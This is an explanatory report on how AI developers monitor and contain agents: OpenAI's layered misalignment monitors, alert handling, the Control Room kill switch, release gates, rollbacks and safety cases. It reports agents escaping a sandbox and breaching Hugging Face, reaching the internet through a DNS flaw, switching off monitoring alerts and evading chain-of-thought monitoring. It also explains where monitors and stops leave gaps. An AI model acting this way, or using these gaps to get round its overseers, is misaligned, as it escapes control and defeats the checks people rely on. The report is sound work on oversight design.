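OpenAI had monitors for misaligned behaviour before July, but they weren't running on the cybersecurity evaluations in which the Hugging Face attack began, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*. The company then expanded the system and described it in posts of August and October 2026. It has four automated layers, and each uses more computing power on fewer cases than the one before.

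1. Activation probes are small classifiers that read the numbers a model computes internally for each token. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, at the price of false alarms.
2. A reviewing model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool calls, with the same context the agent had when it acted.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs the case. It can read the agent's full history and run code in an isolated environment. One version looks for security incidents that need a response, another for behaviour worth studying.
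4. For sensitive workloads, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other telemetry before deciding whether to alert a person.

Probes take little compute because they reuse work the model has already done. A model with 30 billion parameters, like the invented company's, performs roughly 60 billion arithmetic operations per token. A simple probe that multiplies 5,000 of the model's internal numbers by fixed weights and adds up the results needs about 10,000. The probe has to run while the model is running, because the internal numbers take up too much space to store. If the model has 60 layers with 5,000 two-byte numbers each, they take up 600 KB per token, or 60 GB for an attempt of 100,000 tokens, so the log keeps only the probe's score.

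OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. If the probes flag 2% of activity, the reviewing model receives 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.9% of everything, most of it from the random sample. The sample is good at finding recurring problems. A behaviour that the probes miss has a 5% chance of being sampled if it happens once, but a 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ chance, or about 95%, of being sampled at least once if it recurs in 59 separate pieces of activity.

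The layers and the response differ by workload. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI give these details of the October version (Codex is OpenAI's coding agent):

| Workload | Activation probes | Reviewing model | When alerts can page people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on frontier models | Skipped | Every turn, and whenever the agent condenses its history | At any hour |
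| Internal use of Codex | Skipped | Same | Paging switched off |
| Other monitored work | Used | Flagged activity plus the 5% sample | Working hours |

NDTV Profit reports that the probes are skipped because of their sensitivity, which probably means they would flag too much of this work to be a useful filter. In August, OpenAI had said the system started with probes on every sampled token, and hadn't mentioned this exception. A turn can also last for hours, so the company is moving towards reviews at least every 30 minutes.

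OpenAI monitors its most capable models most extensively. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, it monitors every reinforcement-learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which the model has tools. It also monitors most work by models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking.

In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something concerning, and by October top-priority alerts generally reached the security and training teams within 15 minutes. If the teams can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In August, people had to apply this rule themselves, and in October OpenAI was still working on a safeguard to apply it automatically.

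In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring costs roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, with large differences between workloads. If the invented company's $30,700 of weekly testing were all inference, monitoring it would add about $6,100. The cost also depends considerably on the reviewing model. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reported that in March OpenAI was checking its coding agents with GPT-5.4 Thinking at maximum reasoning effort. A smaller reviewer would be cheaper, but OpenAI found that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on GPT-5.6 Terra or Luna, partly because it had tuned the monitoring prompt for Sol. OpenAI published no detection rates, so outsiders can't tell how much any of these monitors miss.

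When a monitor flags a training sample, OpenAI neither lowers the sample's reward nor removes it, because a model penalised for revealing misconduct in its reasoning may learn to hide the reasoning and continue the misconduct. An improvement loop could have the same effect by selection. If the invented company dropped every candidate whose transcripts set off an alert, after a year more of the remaining agents would have clean-looking transcripts, whether because they behaved well or because they hid their misconduct. The company still has to reject a candidate that has broken into another system, but it can limit the pressure to hide misconduct by rejecting candidates only for violations that a person has confirmed, and by keeping the monitors' output away from the proposing agents.

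### How many alerts people can handle

Suppose a company runs 30,000 agents around the clock and checks each one every half hour. That makes 30,000 × 48 = 1.44 million checks a day. If the monitor raises a false alarm on one check in 10,000, people receive 144 false alarms a day.

Reviewing 144 false alarms a day at 15 minutes each takes 36 hours of work, or more than four eight-hour shifts, weekends included. If there is also one real incident each day, only one alert in 145 is genuine, and a tired responder may well dismiss it with the rest. About 96 of the false alarms arrive outside an eight-hour working day. Diario TI reports that false alarms keep OpenAI from running round-the-clock alerts on every workload. If alerts page people only during working hours, an alert raised at 6 p.m. on Friday can wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday.

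An agent that investigates alarms helps if it can dismiss most of the false ones. If it removes 95% of them, about seven a day remain, which one person can examine properly. It will also dismiss some real incidents. If it runs on the same model as the reviewer, both may miss the same problems.

The company could also pause work automatically and let people decide afterwards. Pausing one agent for 30 minutes at each false alarm would waste 72 agent-hours a day out of 720,000, or 0.01%. But if the agents belong to 30 training jobs of 1,000 agents each, and an alert pauses the whole job, the loss is 1,000 times higher, about 10% of all working time. Automatic pauses are therefore much more practical when the system can stop a single agent. OpenAI uses a mild form of automatic pausing for its long-running models. A monitor reads the agent's whole trajectory and can pause the session and alert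 the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

### A fast alert and a slow stop

OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July with the expanded monitors running to see whether they would have helped. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors alerted the security team around 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself, and nobody outside the company has published a check of it. The engineers knew what kind of attack to expect, so the replay is weak evidence of how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar one. It also couldn't show what people would have done with the warning, and in July they had failed to act on several earlier warnings.

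A real incident in September tested the response as well. An agent in a training run exploited weak filtering of DNS, the service that translates website names into network addresses, to contact an outside chatbot from a sandbox that should have had no internet access. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* gives the sequence from OpenAI's incident report. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't. There was confusion about whether it should stop at all, and someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later.

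Detection took up only about 9% of that time. A faster monitor would have saved a few minutes, whereas a working automatic stop and a clear rule about who decides could have saved more than two hours.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened their containment. The pause was the company's second in three months and ended on October 1, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

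### Control Room

On November 9, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping work that uses its models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as covering every research inference workload, including the sampling of agents for training and evaluation. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains the steps:

1. A researcher starts a job, and the job's code requests an identifier from Control Room. Work with agents must also have an approved safety case.
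2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends the identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and produces output only if it may.
4. To stop the job, a person or a monitor sends Control Room a termination order with the identifier.
5. Control Room marks the job as terminated, and the engines refuse all its later requests.

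According to Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA*, the refusal applies to every model and engine the job uses, while other jobs continue. In severe cases, the monitor can give the order without waiting for a person.

OpenAI put the check in the engines because researchers write their own experiment code and change it all the time. A stop button in that code would fail whenever someone forgot to include it or introduced a bug. The company has only a few kinds of inference engine, and every request has to pass through one of them.

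The stop takes up to 35 seconds because of a cache, a temporary store of recent permissions. Suppose 300 jobs together make 3,000 model requests a second. Without a cache, Control Room has to handle 3,000 permission checks a second. If a shared cache keeps each job's permission for 30 seconds, Control Room has to handle only about ten checks a second. But a stopped job can keep getting output until its stored permission expires. At 100 tokens a second, an agent could write 3,500 more tokens in 35 seconds, enough for dozens of short commands. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

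According to OpenAI's wording in The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*, the 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the order. They don't include the time it takes for a monitor to detect something and for people to agree on what to do. In September, those two steps took nearly three hours.

The order also stops only the model's output. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the underlying process may keep running. A script that an agent started a minute earlier could go on copying files. The invented company's stop order should therefore also freeze the sandbox, cut its network connection and cancel the job's keys. Freezing the sandbox is better than deleting it because investigators will want to see what was in memory.

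Control Room is fail-closed, so if it breaks down, or someone switches it off or sabotages it, the engines reject all research requests until it works again. Clubic reports that at launch this applied to all experiments on OpenAI's most advanced models, and that the company planned to extend it to the rest within days. Agents and scripts also continuously search the infrastructure for engines started without the check.

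In a fail-closed design, no research job can use a model while the service is down. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. After a few such outages, researchers will ask for an emergency bypass. Running a second copy of the service in another building is safer than a bypass, because an agent with stolen credentials could use the bypass too.

No independent body has published a test of Control Room. CIOL reports that OpenAI has not released figures on how often Control Room has stopped jobs, figures on how many of those stops followed false alerts, or independent results on its performance under different conditions.

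A company that builds a similar system can rehearse with a decoy. Once a month, at a random hour, an engineer starts a test job that tries to contact a forbidden but harmless address. The logs record the times of the alert, the first human response and the last model output, and the team tries to shorten whichever interval is longest. In a separate drill, an engineer shuts down the permission service during a quiet period and checks that every model stops.

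### What the monitors don't see

Much of OpenAI's monitoring relies on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, notes that OpenAI has reported a newer model is better than its predecessor at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. OpenAI has also reported that agents have weakened or switched off monitoring alerts during internal coding tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026). The invented company should give alert rules the same protection as gates, so that agents can't edit them.

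The company had already found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than earlier models. In a statement quoted in the LessWrong post *astra is hard to monitor*, it warned that if the trend continues in future generations, it would probably soon be much less confident that its current systems could detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour. It is looking at alternatives, including methods that read a model's internal activity. Records of tool calls and network connections will become more important, because they show what an agent did even if its reasoning doesn't reveal it. They are less useful for detecting harm that looks like ordinary work, such as a deliberately weak test.

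Monitors also miss activity that never reaches them. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that less than 0.1% of traffic was not covered by OpenAI's earlier monitor for coding agents, mainly in custom or local set-ups. METR and Redwood Research later tested the version in use until July 21, before the expansion. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that should have been monitored may have gone unreviewed between May and July, because the system didn't review the points where an agent condensed its history. The two figures probably measure different things, since traffic can be connected to a monitor that doesn't read all of it. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the faults they found and is still working on one.

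A company can measure its own monitoring gap by comparing the number of tokens its models produced with the number its monitors read. The first count has to come from the inference engines, because a gateway like the one in Fastly's *Monitoring AI usage with AI Runtime Control* records only the requests that pass through it.

Monitoring is less thorough outside the laboratory. OpenAI runs a version of its monitoring on customers' tool use with models above its critical cybersecurity threshold. This version can pause a conversation and alert business customers, but it doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's human reviewers. It covers tool use through OpenAI's Responses API but not through its Chat Completions API. The monitor may have less context when OpenAI has promised not to retain a customer's data. A company that rents its model therefore needs its own monitors and logs of its agents'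 actions.

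## Deciding which changes go live and undoing them

Stopping one job doesn't fix a fault in the version that customers use, because the next session starts the same version again. The company therefore needs gates that block faulty changes before they go live, and a quick way to restore the previous version when a faulty change gets through.

### Seven gates, cheapest first

A change to the coding agent's prompts, tools, skills or harness code can go through seven gates:

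| Gate | What happens | What it can catch that earlier gates miss |
|---|---|---|
| Static checks | Programs and models read the files without running them | Broken syntax, a leaked password, a new permission |
| Sandbox tests | The candidate attempts the development tasks | A tool that looks correct but crashes, or that the agent never uses |
| Held-out comparison | Old and new versions attempt tasks that no proposing agent has seen | A gain that exists only on familiar tasks |
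| Regression and safety tests | The candidate repeats tasks that used to work and faces requests it should refuse | Damage hidden by a higher average |
| Trial on copied traffic | The candidate works on copies of real jobs, and customers never see the results | Jobs unlike any in the tests, and their cost |
| Canary | The candidate serves a small share of real sessions | How customers respond |
| Full release | The candidate serves everyone, in steps | Rare faults and problems under heavy load |

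All 64 weekly candidates can go through the static checks, which take seconds. A canary takes days, and the company can run only about two a week, so the earlier gates have to reject nearly all the candidates.

Salesforce, a business-software company, uses the first two gates in a loop that improves a skill for writing other skills. Sechdeva's *Closing the Loop* describes a script with 21 exact rules, including ones on naming, description length and conflicts between skills. A skill can satisfy all of them and still never activate, so Salesforce also loads each new skill alongside more than 80 others and sends 20 requests, ten that should activate it and ten that shouldn't.

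A model can also review the text of a change. *A Wrong Turn Does Not Ruin the Journey* (2026) has a model compare the old and new versions of a skill. The model rejects an edit that drops a useful rule without good reason, or that only patches the failures that prompted it. This is quick, but the model can only predict what the new text will do.

The held-out comparison matters most when a loop has worked on the same tasks for a long time. *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) describes a pipeline that improves an agent one release candidate at a time. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, the final agent passed 78.5% of the development tasks but scored only 34.2% on the held-out test. Differences in difficulty or scoring may explain part of the gap, but the development score alone would have been very misleading.

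Zhang's regression gate counts the tasks that a candidate fixes and breaks. On a test of tool use, one candidate fixed 42 tasks and broke 28, and the gate rejected it despite the net gain. On WebArena, removing the gate raised the final test score from 34.2% to 35.0% but also raised the number of broken tasks from 18 to 95. Customers who rely on the agent for a particular job would probably prefer the lower score with fewer broken tasks.

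The company can't reject every candidate that seems to break a task, because some tasks fail by chance. When the auditor ran the unchanged agent twice, 30 of 400 results differed, so about 15 tasks would appear broken even without a change. Candidate 7c1e failed ten tasks that the current version had passed. The company should run those ten several more times with both versions, and count a task as broken only if the new version keeps doing worse.

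Safety tests also have to measure whether the agent still does its job, because a coding agent that refused every request would score well on safety. In *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) built a filter for a simulated robot's actions. It removed at least 98% of safety violations on five of six tasks, mainly by stopping the robot from moving. The robot completed no tasks with the filter on, although it rarely completed any without it.

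For the trial on copied traffic, the company can replay past jobs. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how LinkedIn does this with anonymised conversations for a support agent whose prompts evolve in a roughly weekly loop. Replays can't show how a customer would answer a question that only the new version asks. The tools must connect to stand-in services, or a replayed refund request could pay the customer twice.

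### How long a canary takes

The canary is the first gate at which a candidate can harm customers. According to Google's *Canarying Releases*, it requires a way to deploy a change to part of a service, a way to evaluate the result, and a way to feed that evaluation into the release process. Google's tool compares the canary with a control group that runs the old version, according to *Canary Analysis* (2018). It tests whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control, not whether the service is healthy in absolute terms. If both groups run at the same time, a network problem affects both, so the company doesn't blame the new version for it.

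Suppose 2% of the coding agent's sessions fail. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 3%, and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of sessions needed for each version is:

(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / 0.01² ≈ 3,000

The company has 20,000 sessions a day and sends 5% of them, or 1,000, to the canary, so the test takes three days. If the failure rate really has risen to 3%, the canary causes about 30 extra failures. Releasing the version to everyone for those three days would cause about 600.

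The old version still serves the other 19,000 sessions a day, so the control group can be much larger than the canary. If all of those sessions are used as the control, the canary needs only about 1,900 sessions, which takes just under two days.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends sending 5–10% of traffic to a changed prompt for 24–48 hours. That test would have only about a 40–65% chance of detecting the rise to 3% if it used equal groups and 5% of this company's traffic. It would easily detect a serious fault, since detecting a rise to 10% takes about 110 sessions, or less than three hours.

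Engineers will want to look at the results early. If they apply the same 5% test at the end of each of the three days, the chance of a false alarm rises to about 10%. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes how Netflix avoids this problem with sequential tests, which allow continuous checking. Software can then stop a bad canary as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

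The 3,000 sessions also have to be independent, but a customer with an unusual project may have several failures in a row. In a two-week trial, LinkedIn kept each user on one version and analyzed the results by user rather than by conversation, which reduced the measured gain on one outcome from 10.0 to 8.1 standard errors. A canary with the same degree of clustering would need about 1.5 times as many sessions, or 4,500.

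In the LinkedIn trial, the share of product questions that users resolved without a human rose from 33.7% to 42.7% with the new version. LinkedIn reported these figures itself. The new version combined several changes, so the trial can't show which of them helped.

A canary will probably miss rare faults. A fault that affects one session in 10,000 has only a 26% chance of appearing in 3,000 sessions, but it will appear about twice a day after full release. The old version should therefore stay ready for some time after the release. It may also still be running unfinished tasks. Ge and colleagues report that Anthropic ran old and new versions of its research agent side by side and moved traffic gradually, so that an update didn't disrupt agents in the middle of a task.

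### Changes that pass alone and fail together

Two candidate changes can each pass every gate and still cause a fault when combined. Suppose one makes the function-lookup tool return only the first match, to save tokens, and the other adds an instruction not to open a file if the lookup has already returned the function the agent needs. In a project with two functions of the same name, an agent with both changes may edit the wrong function without seeing the right one.

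Ten candidates make 45 pairs and more than 1,000 possible combinations, so the company can't test them all. It only has to test the combination it plans to release. If two candidates descend from version a952 and the company promotes one, the build service has to apply the other's change to the newly promoted version. This creates a new version, which also has to pass the gates.

Anthropic released a change of this kind in its coding agent, Claude Code, in April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces about a month of complaints to three changes, one of which was a prompt instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. The instruction passed several weeks of internal testing, but combined with other prompt changes, it made the agent worse at coding. Engineers later removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader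 set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop.

The second change was meant to clear the agent's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. A bug also cleared it on every later turn, so the agent lost the record of why it had made its edits. Code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff all missed the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so tests that never leave a session idle that long can't find it.

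The third change lowered the agent's default reasoning effort. Based on internal tests, Anthropic expected slightly worse results and much shorter waits, but users disliked the trade-off and the company reversed the change after about five weeks. The three changes reached different users at different times, so at first the complaints were hard to tell from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic has since added broader evaluations, gradual rollouts and soak periods for changes that might make the agent less capable. In a soak period, a change runs for a while before wider release.

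### Catching a regression before or after release

A company could save time by releasing changes quickly and rolling back any that lower performance. Qin and colleagues compared this policy with a gate, using a simulated two-armed robot that had to fit a peg into a hole. The robot's skills were neural networks that continued to train. The researchers ran each policy four times, and in each run they damaged three new versions by adding random noise to the weights.

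| Policy | Damaged versions caught | Average loss of reward on release | Undamaged versions rejected or rolled back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate: reject if held-out reward is more than 10% below the old version's | 12 of 12, before release | None | 22.5% |
| Rollback: restore the old version if reward in use falls more than 15% below the recent median | 9 of 12, after release | 17.6% | None |
| Neither | None | 14.5% | None |

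The gate's perfect record of rejecting damaged versions is weak evidence that it works well, because the damage lowered held-out reward by 16–36% and the gate rejected any drop over 10%. The rate at which it rejected undamaged versions is more informative. That rate ranged from 0% to 50% across runs, though some of those rejections may have been correct, since ordinary training can also make a skill worse.

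Rollback caught all three damaged versions in three runs and none in the fourth, an average of 2.2 per run. In the fourth run, the measured drops were 9.5%, 6.0% and 13.4%, all within the 15% that the rule allowed.

A series of small losses could get past both rules. If ten successive versions each lose 5%, performance falls to about 60% of its original level (0.95¹⁰), and the recent median falls with it. Both rules should therefore also compare each version with a fixed older one. The gate should come first because it can stop a bad change before it reaches customers. Rollback is for faults that appear only in use.

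### Restoring the old behaviour

A rollback also has to bring back the old behaviour. Wang and Qi tested this on their simulated airline agent. They first ran the unchanged agent twice, and 95% of the tasks had the same outcome both times. They then changed its system prompt and restored the stored copy. The restored agent also matched the original on 95% of tasks, so it differed no more than chance would explain.

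They also had the software that proposes changes write an undo without seeing the old prompt, as a platform might have to do after overwriting a fine-tuned model. Its three attempts reproduced 75%, 83% and 90% of the original outcomes, compared with 98% for repeated runs of the original agent on the same tasks. The verifier rejected all three, so a platform without a stored copy would have had to keep the bad change. The three undos were close rewrites of one another, so this tested only one kind of undo.

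Even a perfect rollback can't repair outcomes produced while the change was live. Wang and Qi put three approved changes into an agent, one at a time, and ran 50 tasks with each. The outcome changed on 24%, 28% and 24% of tasks, compared with 8% when they reran the unchanged agent, so the changes altered about 17% of outcomes beyond normal variation. The average score hardly moved because 20 outcomes went from success to failure and 18 went from failure to success.

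If a change to the coding agent altered the same share of outcomes, it would affect about 510 sessions in a canary of 3,000, and 3,400 a day after full release. Some outcomes would improve, but the average wouldn't matter to a customer whose repair used to work and now fails.

The speed of a rollback depends on what the company has kept ready. At LinkedIn, rebuilding a corrupted search index took hours. The team learned to redirect queries to a pool of content it knew was safe, which cut recovery to minutes.

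### The rule for unattended changes

Wang and Qi's rule for changes that go live without human approval follows from these results. Any verifier will sometimes approve a bad change. If the platform has kept the old version, it can restore it without another approval. Otherwise, it must generate an undo and submit it to the same verifier that approved the bad change. A stronger verifier approves fewer bad changes, but without the old version, those it does approve are still hard to reverse.

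Easy rollback doesn't make up for a weak verifier either. If the verifier approved bad changes as often as good ones, the loop would release and withdraw changes more or less at random, and each change would affect outcomes for customers while it was live. The rule therefore requires both a stored old version and a measured verifier strength above the platform's minimum.

The platform judges a change only if the old version is available and the verifier's strength has been measured. It then admits the change if the verifier approves it and rejects the change if the verifier finds it worse. If either condition is not met, the platform leaves the change undecided and records the reason for a person to see. Without this third outcome, the database might list the change as a failure, and the agents that propose changes would avoid an idea that nobody had properly judged.

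On Uniphore's platform, changes to prompts, tool definitions and skills can go live unattended. Weight updates need a person's approval, even though the platform keeps the old weights, because the updates are checked by a model judge of the kind that failed silently in Wang and Qi's tests.

The experiments support only part of this policy. Wang and Qi tested prompt changes in simulation, but not weight updates or changes to tools or skills. They also excluded adversarial and misaligned agents, which might behave well until full release or try to delete the version that would replace them. The company should keep old versions in storage that no agent can write to.

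### What a rollback can't take back

Restoring the old version of a system doesn't take back refunds or messages the new version sent. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three conditions for undoing an action exactly: the earlier state was recorded in full; the agent, or whoever it acts for, can restore that state without another person's help; and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. An email fails the third condition as soon as the recipient receives it. A mistaken refund usually fails the second, because the customer has to return the money.

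The company can still reduce the damage. It can send a correction after a wrong email or cancel a booking for a fee, to take two examples from *Revisable by Design* (2026). Engineers call this compensation. It goes back to the saga, a database method from 1987 in which each step has a compensating action, and after a failure the system carries out these actions in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) describes how researchers are adapting sagas for agents.

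The company has to find a bad version's actions before it can compensate for them. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed offered any rollback mechanism, and recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. The invented company can do this by attaching the manifest hash and session number to every message, payment and published package. After a rollback, it can find everything that needs a correction with one search. Each payment also needs its own identifier so that an agent restarting after a crash can't make the same payment twice.

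Undoing a change can do damage. If an agent edits a file and a colleague later improves another paragraph, restoring the version saved before the agent's edit also deletes the colleague's work. In tests by Waghmare and Sufi, a merge that compared the saved, agent-edited and current versions kept later changes in separate paragraphs and left overlapping ones for someone to resolve.

The company could also require a person to approve each action that is hard to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi applied such a rule to recordings of 1,209 ordinary agent runs and found that it would have required 1,904 approvals. At that rate, the company's 20,000 daily sessions would produce about 31,500 requests. If each took 30 seconds, people would spend 262 hours a day on them. Requiring approval only for high-severity actions cut the requests in the recorded runs from 1,904 to 1,087, but it covered only 9 of the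 29 actions linked to successful attacks, while the broader rule covered all 29.

It is better to withhold some of a new version's authority at first. During the canary, the coding agent could prepare packages but not publish them. It would gain permission to publish only after its packages had passed review for a week or two.

### When human sign-off helps

A person's approval adds information when that person knows something the gates can't measure. A reviewer may know that a customer's contract forbids a certain action, or that the tests for a feature are out of date. If the reviewer sees only a list of passed tests and an "approve" button, their approval adds almost no information.

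Waghmare and Sufi's study shows how easily review can become routine. One of them rated 148 tools by how reversible their actions are. For 139 of these, the reviewer approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. At least one proposed rating was wrong, because it classed a search tool as read-only when the tool could also write a file. The paper therefore doesn't present the ratings as independent evidence.

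Salesforce's weekly loop keeps each review small. It collects human reviewers' comments on new skills, looks for recurring ones, and has an agent revise the skill-writing instructions to address them. It runs only after people have merged at least 15 new skills, and only if none of its earlier proposals is still open. Each run can make at most five improvements and change at most 100 lines, which a reviewer can read properly in a few minutes. The run stops if any test result gets worse. Otherwise, a person receives a draft to review.

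The loop changed the instructions in only two of its first six cycles. Sechdeva takes this as a sign that the loop had run out of things to fix. Salesforce's conventions then changed before the seventh cycle, reviewers began to flag outdated guidance, and the loop made five corrections. This is the company's own account, and nobody outside has checked it. The measure of success is also weak, because recurring comments can become rarer when reviewers pay less attention, even if the skills haven't improved.

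Salesforce already lets some changes it considers low-risk merge without a person, including changes to evaluation datasets and bot configurations. The invented company would instead send changes to evaluation data through its slower approval track.

A reviewer who has approved 100 changes in a row may have received 100 good ones, or may have stopped reading them. The company can test reviewers by occasionally adding a change with a known fault, which the pipeline blocks even if they approve it. If reviewers miss most of the planted faults, the company should ask them to review fewer changes and give them more time for each. They should still review new weights, wider permissions and any change the platform has left undecided.

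## Moving a successor model from research to release

The seven gates suit changes to the coding agent's prompts, tools, skills and harness code. If the invented company replaces the agent's model instead, the manifest shows only a new hash for the weights, so reviewers have no readable edit to check. The company has to run the successor to find out how it behaves.

Running a successor model carries risks long before any customer uses it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks with working tools, so it takes real actions while still in training. The Hugging Face attack involved a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so a review just before public release would not have covered it.

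A successor may also help build the model after it, by writing training code, producing training data or grading other models' answers. Suppose the company discovers after two months that its successor has been giving high grades to code that hides errors. Restoring the old weights takes minutes, but any model trained on those grades keeps what it learned. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026, a training pipeline should make it easy to find every later use of a misaligned model, such as data generation or grading. The registry can do this if each dataset's lineage lists the models that wrote or graded it.

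OpenAI has warned that people could lose practical control over AI development as AI does more of the research, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

### Three stages

In November 2026 OpenAI described three stages that a new model goes through:

| Stage | Who uses the model, and what it can reach | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in sandboxes, without live internet access | Sandboxing and monitoring, because its alignment is still uncertain |
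| Internal deployment | Employees use it for practical work, and can let it reach the internet, Slack, code and internal infrastructure | Alignment, system-level controls, and monitoring wherever it uses tools |
| External deployment | People and organisations outside OpenAI use it, some of them on their own computers | Alignment and system-level controls, with monitoring in most settings |

Before a model can advance, a safety review must consider whether its combined protections are enough for its capabilities and access. The move into internal deployment deserves the most scrutiny because the model leaves a sealed environment and gains access to the company's own code and messages, while outsiders may not know that it exists. IT之家 lists the main dangers at this stage as getting around safety restrictions, leaking data and sending sensitive information to unauthorised destinations.

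The November account is vague about who decides. It says that a group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, "may" review these decisions and that a board committee may oversee them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, specifies that the group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board committee oversees the decision. The framework also sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. At High, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before it deploys the model. At Critical, it also needs them during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might be at the Critical level in cybersecurity and then required stricter monitoring of all Astra's work with tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber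 risks* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reported that month that the company was also planning to revise the framework.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It requires a written justification of why the remaining risk is acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the justification. It also treats a one-time test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound, since a better harness may get more out of the same model. However, the framework applies to externally deployed models, and to internal ones only "in some cases", for risks that come from getting around oversight. Its coverage is therefore weakest when a successor starts to help with research.

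annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a simple rule for that stage. The developer files the hash of each checkpoint with an auditor, and nobody may use the checkpoint internally, except for safety testing, until a fixed number of days has passed. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90. Training could continue in the meantime, because a rule that also stopped training would encourage developers to take fewer checkpoints for testing. If a company filed a checkpoint every week, its employees would work with weights between 10 and 17 days old. The hash prevents the company from testing one version and using another. A waiting period can't guarantee good tests, but it does remove the incentive to cut them short so that employees can start using the model sooner.

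In Anthropic's published practice, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets the rules, risk reports assess the dangers from its models and the safeguards against them, and a system card gives the test results for each new model. The version of the policy that took effect in February 2026 dropped a pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI made a comparable exception in 2025, saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

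Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants a law that requires risk reports with independent audits. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports this but doubts that anyone could write reporting requirements that an unwilling company couldn't game. Test results in a system card also have limits. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes a November 2026 Anthropic paper arguing that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

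### A safety case for a training run

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated activity is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use safety cases to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

OpenAI's September guidelines apply this idea to reinforcement learning on frontier models. The company wants structured safety documents before such a run continues. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new capabilities make AI models hard to assess as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear plants.

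The documents should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. In alignment training, agents and people check the training tasks for flaws that would let a model score by cheating. The developer also tracks how often the model recognises that it is being tested, and blocks the run if this reaches a set level. The Indian Express adds that automated graders shouldn't see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it. Containment includes red-teaming the sandbox and everything around it. For monitoring, the run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

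卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, sets out the rules for judging the case:

1. A second person writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
2. Senior leaders review the case, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.
3. The leaders in charge of the run are accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews.
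4. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.
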